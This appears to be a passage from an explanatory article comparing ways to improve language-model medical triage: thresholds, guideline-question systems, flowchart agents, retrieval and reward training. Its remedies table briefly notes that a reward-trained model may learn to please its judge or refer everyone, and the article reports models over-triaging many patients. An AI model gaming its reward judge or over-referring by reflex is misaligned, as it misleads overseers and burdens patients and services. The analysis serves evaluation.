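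At the 50% threshold, 24 of the 200 cases flip, all of them emergencies. At 10%, those 24 are well above the threshold, and only 14 cases flip, all of them mild. Under-triage also falls from 17% to 5%. Patients with emergencies are better off, but the developer could have had the same result by changing the threshold alone. Lowering the threshold would have raised the flip rate if many more cases had estimates near 10%.

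To find out whether training improved judgement, the tester adjusts one model's threshold until both models have the same false-alarm rate. In this example, raising the trained model's threshold until it needlessly refers 15% of mild cases restores the original figures of 83% of emergencies caught and a 12% flip rate. If it still caught 90% of emergencies and had a flip rate of 7% at that threshold, training would have made it both better at recognising emergencies and more consistent.

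This comparison needs a risk estimate for every answer, which the tester can request in a separate query. If a model's advice does not follow its estimates, the tester can instead state in the prompt how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, vary that ratio, and record how many emergencies the model catches at each false-alarm rate.

The versions with an added red flag provide a simpler check. If the model already sends a mild case to hospital, adding a red flag cannot make its advice more urgent. The share of mild cases in which the advice changes would therefore fall from 85% to 60% in this example, even if the model refers every patient with a red flag, and better judgement would not cause such a fall.

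### Having the model follow a nurse's guideline

A stated cost ratio or an external threshold is the simplest remedy for a model that refers too few or too many people. Neither helps when the model's triage disposition departs from the standard a service has agreed to follow. Telephone nurses keep to such a standard by using written guidelines, which list questions for each complaint in order of urgency. The first question answered yes determines the disposition.

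Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system that has a language model carry out this procedure. It reads a nurse's note and extracts the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A search narrows 314 adult guidelines to 50 candidates. The model picks one and answers its yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has vomited blood. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then finds the most urgent question answered yes and returns its disposition. Some questions also send the case to a more suitable guideline.

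The team tested the system on 566 invented cases with 14 possible dispositions, and on a published subset of 50. They compared it with three simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.2: asking it directly, having it search the web first, and pasting the chosen guideline into its prompt.

| | ALLMTS | Guideline pasted in | Asked directly | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disposition, 566 cases | 95% | 90% | 47% | 50% |
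| Over-triaged, 566 cases | 2% | 4% | 44% | 39% |
| Under-triaged, 566 cases | 4% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Over-triaged, 50 cases | 0% | 6% | 44% | 48% |
| Answer varied over ten runs, 50 cases | 6% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| Wrong on all ten runs, of 50 cases | 0 | 1 | 12 | 9 |

The last two rows use five broad bands of urgency. Over-triage on the subset was as high as 46% with direct prompting and 50% with web search, depending on how the team grouped the dispositions.

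Unlike the hypothetical trained model, ALLMTS became more consistent while over-triaging far fewer patients. But its advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Over-triage here means any step up the 14-level scale, such as seeing a doctor within 24 hours instead of three days, so the 44% of patients over-triaged by direct prompting were not all sent to hospital. When the model chose among the five broad bands, it over-triaged 25% of the full set. Direct prompting also required the model to match one publisher's scale without seeing its rules. Pasting in the guideline, which contains those rules, closed most of the gap.

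The test also favoured ALLMTS. The guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, each to test one question in one guideline, and the company that built the system was the publisher's software partner. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. The system's accuracy was only 41% on an outside set of 43 cases and 58% on another of 37. Experts judged that those cases gave too little information to triage without asking a question, which is also true of many messages from patients.

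The 50-case subset leaves out four of the 14 dispositions. Two send a pregnant patient to the labour ward, one immediately and the other after a doctor's advice. The other two are a laboratory test within 24 hours and a call to the doctor when the office opens. The full set covers all four, but neither set includes children. On the subset, a panel of five nurses chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time, compared with 98% for ALLMTS, a gap of about two cases out of 50.

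The most dangerous weakness is that ALLMTS treats anything missing from the note as absent. If the man with asthma does not mention that he can speak only two or three words at a time, the system answers no to the question about that symptom. The team is developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown and ask the caller. In nine of the 566 cases, no question had a positive answer and the system gave no disposition. A service could pass such cases to a nurse, since it would at least see that the disposition was missing.

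### Flowcharts that ask the questions

A system from the University of California San Diego works from a conversation with the patient rather than a finished note. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the system follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association and that the study appeared in *Nature Health* in April. One software agent picks a flowchart based on the patient's complaint, age and sex. Another interprets the patient's replies, even when they aren't a plain yes or no, and a third rephrases the clinical questions in everyday language. The conversation ends with advice to manage the problem at home, book an appointment or seek emergency care.

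In more than 30,000 simulated interactions, the system chose the correct flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with over 99% accuracy. Neither figure measures how many patients would get the right disposition. If a flowchart has eight steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it completes 92% of flowcharts without an error. Multiplying that by 84% means about 78% of patients get the right flowchart and go through it correctly.

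The true share of cases with the right disposition could be higher, because a wrong chart may lead to the same advice as the right one. But following the wrong chart perfectly can be dangerous if it has no question about the patient's red flag. Choosing the chart is therefore the step to improve first, and asking a few questions about immediate danger before that choice would limit the harm.

### Retrieval of guidelines and past cases

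Retrieval constrains the model less than either of these systems does, because a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, but the model still chooses the disposition. Wong and Wong gave DeepSeek-V3 up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and a few similar patients from a database of 3,000 other visits to the same hospital. The model made a provisional recommendation from each source and then reconciled them.

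With retrieval, accuracy on the 236 real triage notes rose from 54% to 80%. Across three bands of urgency, the number of over-triaged patients fell from 68 to 30, and the number of under-triaged patients from 4 to 3. Without retrieval, the model recognised all 46 patients who needed immediate care but placed four urgent patients in the non-urgent band. With retrieval, the three patients it under-triaged all needed immediate care, and it placed them in the urgent band. At that hospital, urgent patients wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent ones about four hours, so it is debatable which errors are worse. With so few errors, the change in under-triage could also be due to chance.

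The study includes a comparison at nearly equal false-alarm rates. Wong and Wong counted patients as high-risk if they later died or needed hospital admission, substantial acute treatment or more intensive care.

| | High-risk patients given enough priority | Low-risk patients given too much |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses at first triage | 117 of 130 (90%) | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Model without retrieval | 122 of 130 (94%) | 30 of 96 (31%) |
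| Model with retrieval | 124 of 130 (95%) | 19 of 96 (20%) |

The model without retrieval found more high-risk patients than the nurses did but raised many more false alarms, so a lower threshold for labeling patients high-risk could explain the difference. With retrieval, it found seven more high-risk patients than the nurses and raised only one more false alarm, which a lower threshold alone would probably not produce. But admission is an imperfect measure of risk, and all the patients came from one hospital.

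Retrieved guidelines helped most with the most critical patients, and past cases helped most with patients in the middle of the scale, where written rules are less decisive. But nobody had checked the triage levels of the past cases, so the model may repeat any mistakes in them. The quality of the retrieved material matters, since searching the open web barely improved accuracy in the ALLMTS test and made the answers less stable.

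### Choosing between the remedies

The comparison should also include a model trained to imitate high-scoring answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this imitation raised appropriateness where the additive reward lowered it. But imitation lowered Qwen3-4B's score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5, so a developer who chooses it should check whether the model has lost other abilities.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost | How it fails | What a clinician can check |
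|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cost ratio or external threshold | Too few or too many referrals | Labelled local cases, if the threshold is external | Cannot correct poor ranking of patients | The ratio or threshold, and its results |
| Guideline questions | Departures from an agreed standard | Maintained guidelines and several model queries per case | Treats missing facts as absent | The question and answer that decided the case |
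| Flowchart conversation | Missing information | Maintained flowcharts | Follows the wrong chart | Every step of the conversation |
| Retrieval | Errors in the middle of the scale | A case database and about a minute per patient | Repeats errors in past cases | The retrieved material, but not how the model weighed it |
| Imitation | The content and form of answers | Good example answers | Weakens other abilities | The examples and test results |
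| Reward training | Behaviour that is hard to write as rules | Criteria, a judge and new training for each model | Learns to please the judge or refer everyone | The criteria and test results |

Guideline questions and flowcharts are the easiest to audit, because a clinician can find the step where a decision went wrong and correct the rule for every later patient. Retrieval provides the documents and an explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. With a trained model, a clinician can judge only the result, and correcting an error may require another round of training that changes other behaviour.

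Remedies outside the model are also easier to keep when a developer changes models, whereas the replacement for a reward-trained model needs its own reward training. Wong and Wong tried their retrieval system with Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, without training either. Weighted kappa rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for Claude 3.7 and from 0.78 to 0.89 for GPT-4o, though these were single runs.

A sensible order is to set the threshold first, then add the guideline to the prompt, then try a system that works through the questions. Each takes little effort to test on the 200 cases. Reward training is worth the extra effort only if it beats the best of these at the same false-alarm rate.

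### When reward training is still the better choice

Reward training remains the better choice for behaviour that no guideline spells out. A guideline can establish that the man with asthma needs emergency care, but it may not cover how to question someone who gives vague answers, or how to word the advice so that a frightened person acts on it. A developer can't write down every good way to do these things, but clinicians can often tell which of two answers does them better.

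Training also suits services whose patients often fall outside the available guidelines. Yang and colleagues report that the gains from their reusable criteria carried over to a medical test with different questions and a different kind of rubric. They did not measure under-triage separately, so this result supports training for broad medical conversation more than for dispositions. Training may also be more practical where a clinic must run a small model on its own computer and would otherwise have to query it several times or process each patient for a minute.

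Finally, a model may rank patients so poorly that no threshold works, and may also answer the guideline's questions incorrectly even when they are in its prompt. A developer could then use reward training to teach it to answer those questions correctly, while the guideline still determines the disposition. Where clinicians have already recorded the right answers, a short program can score each yes or no without a judge.
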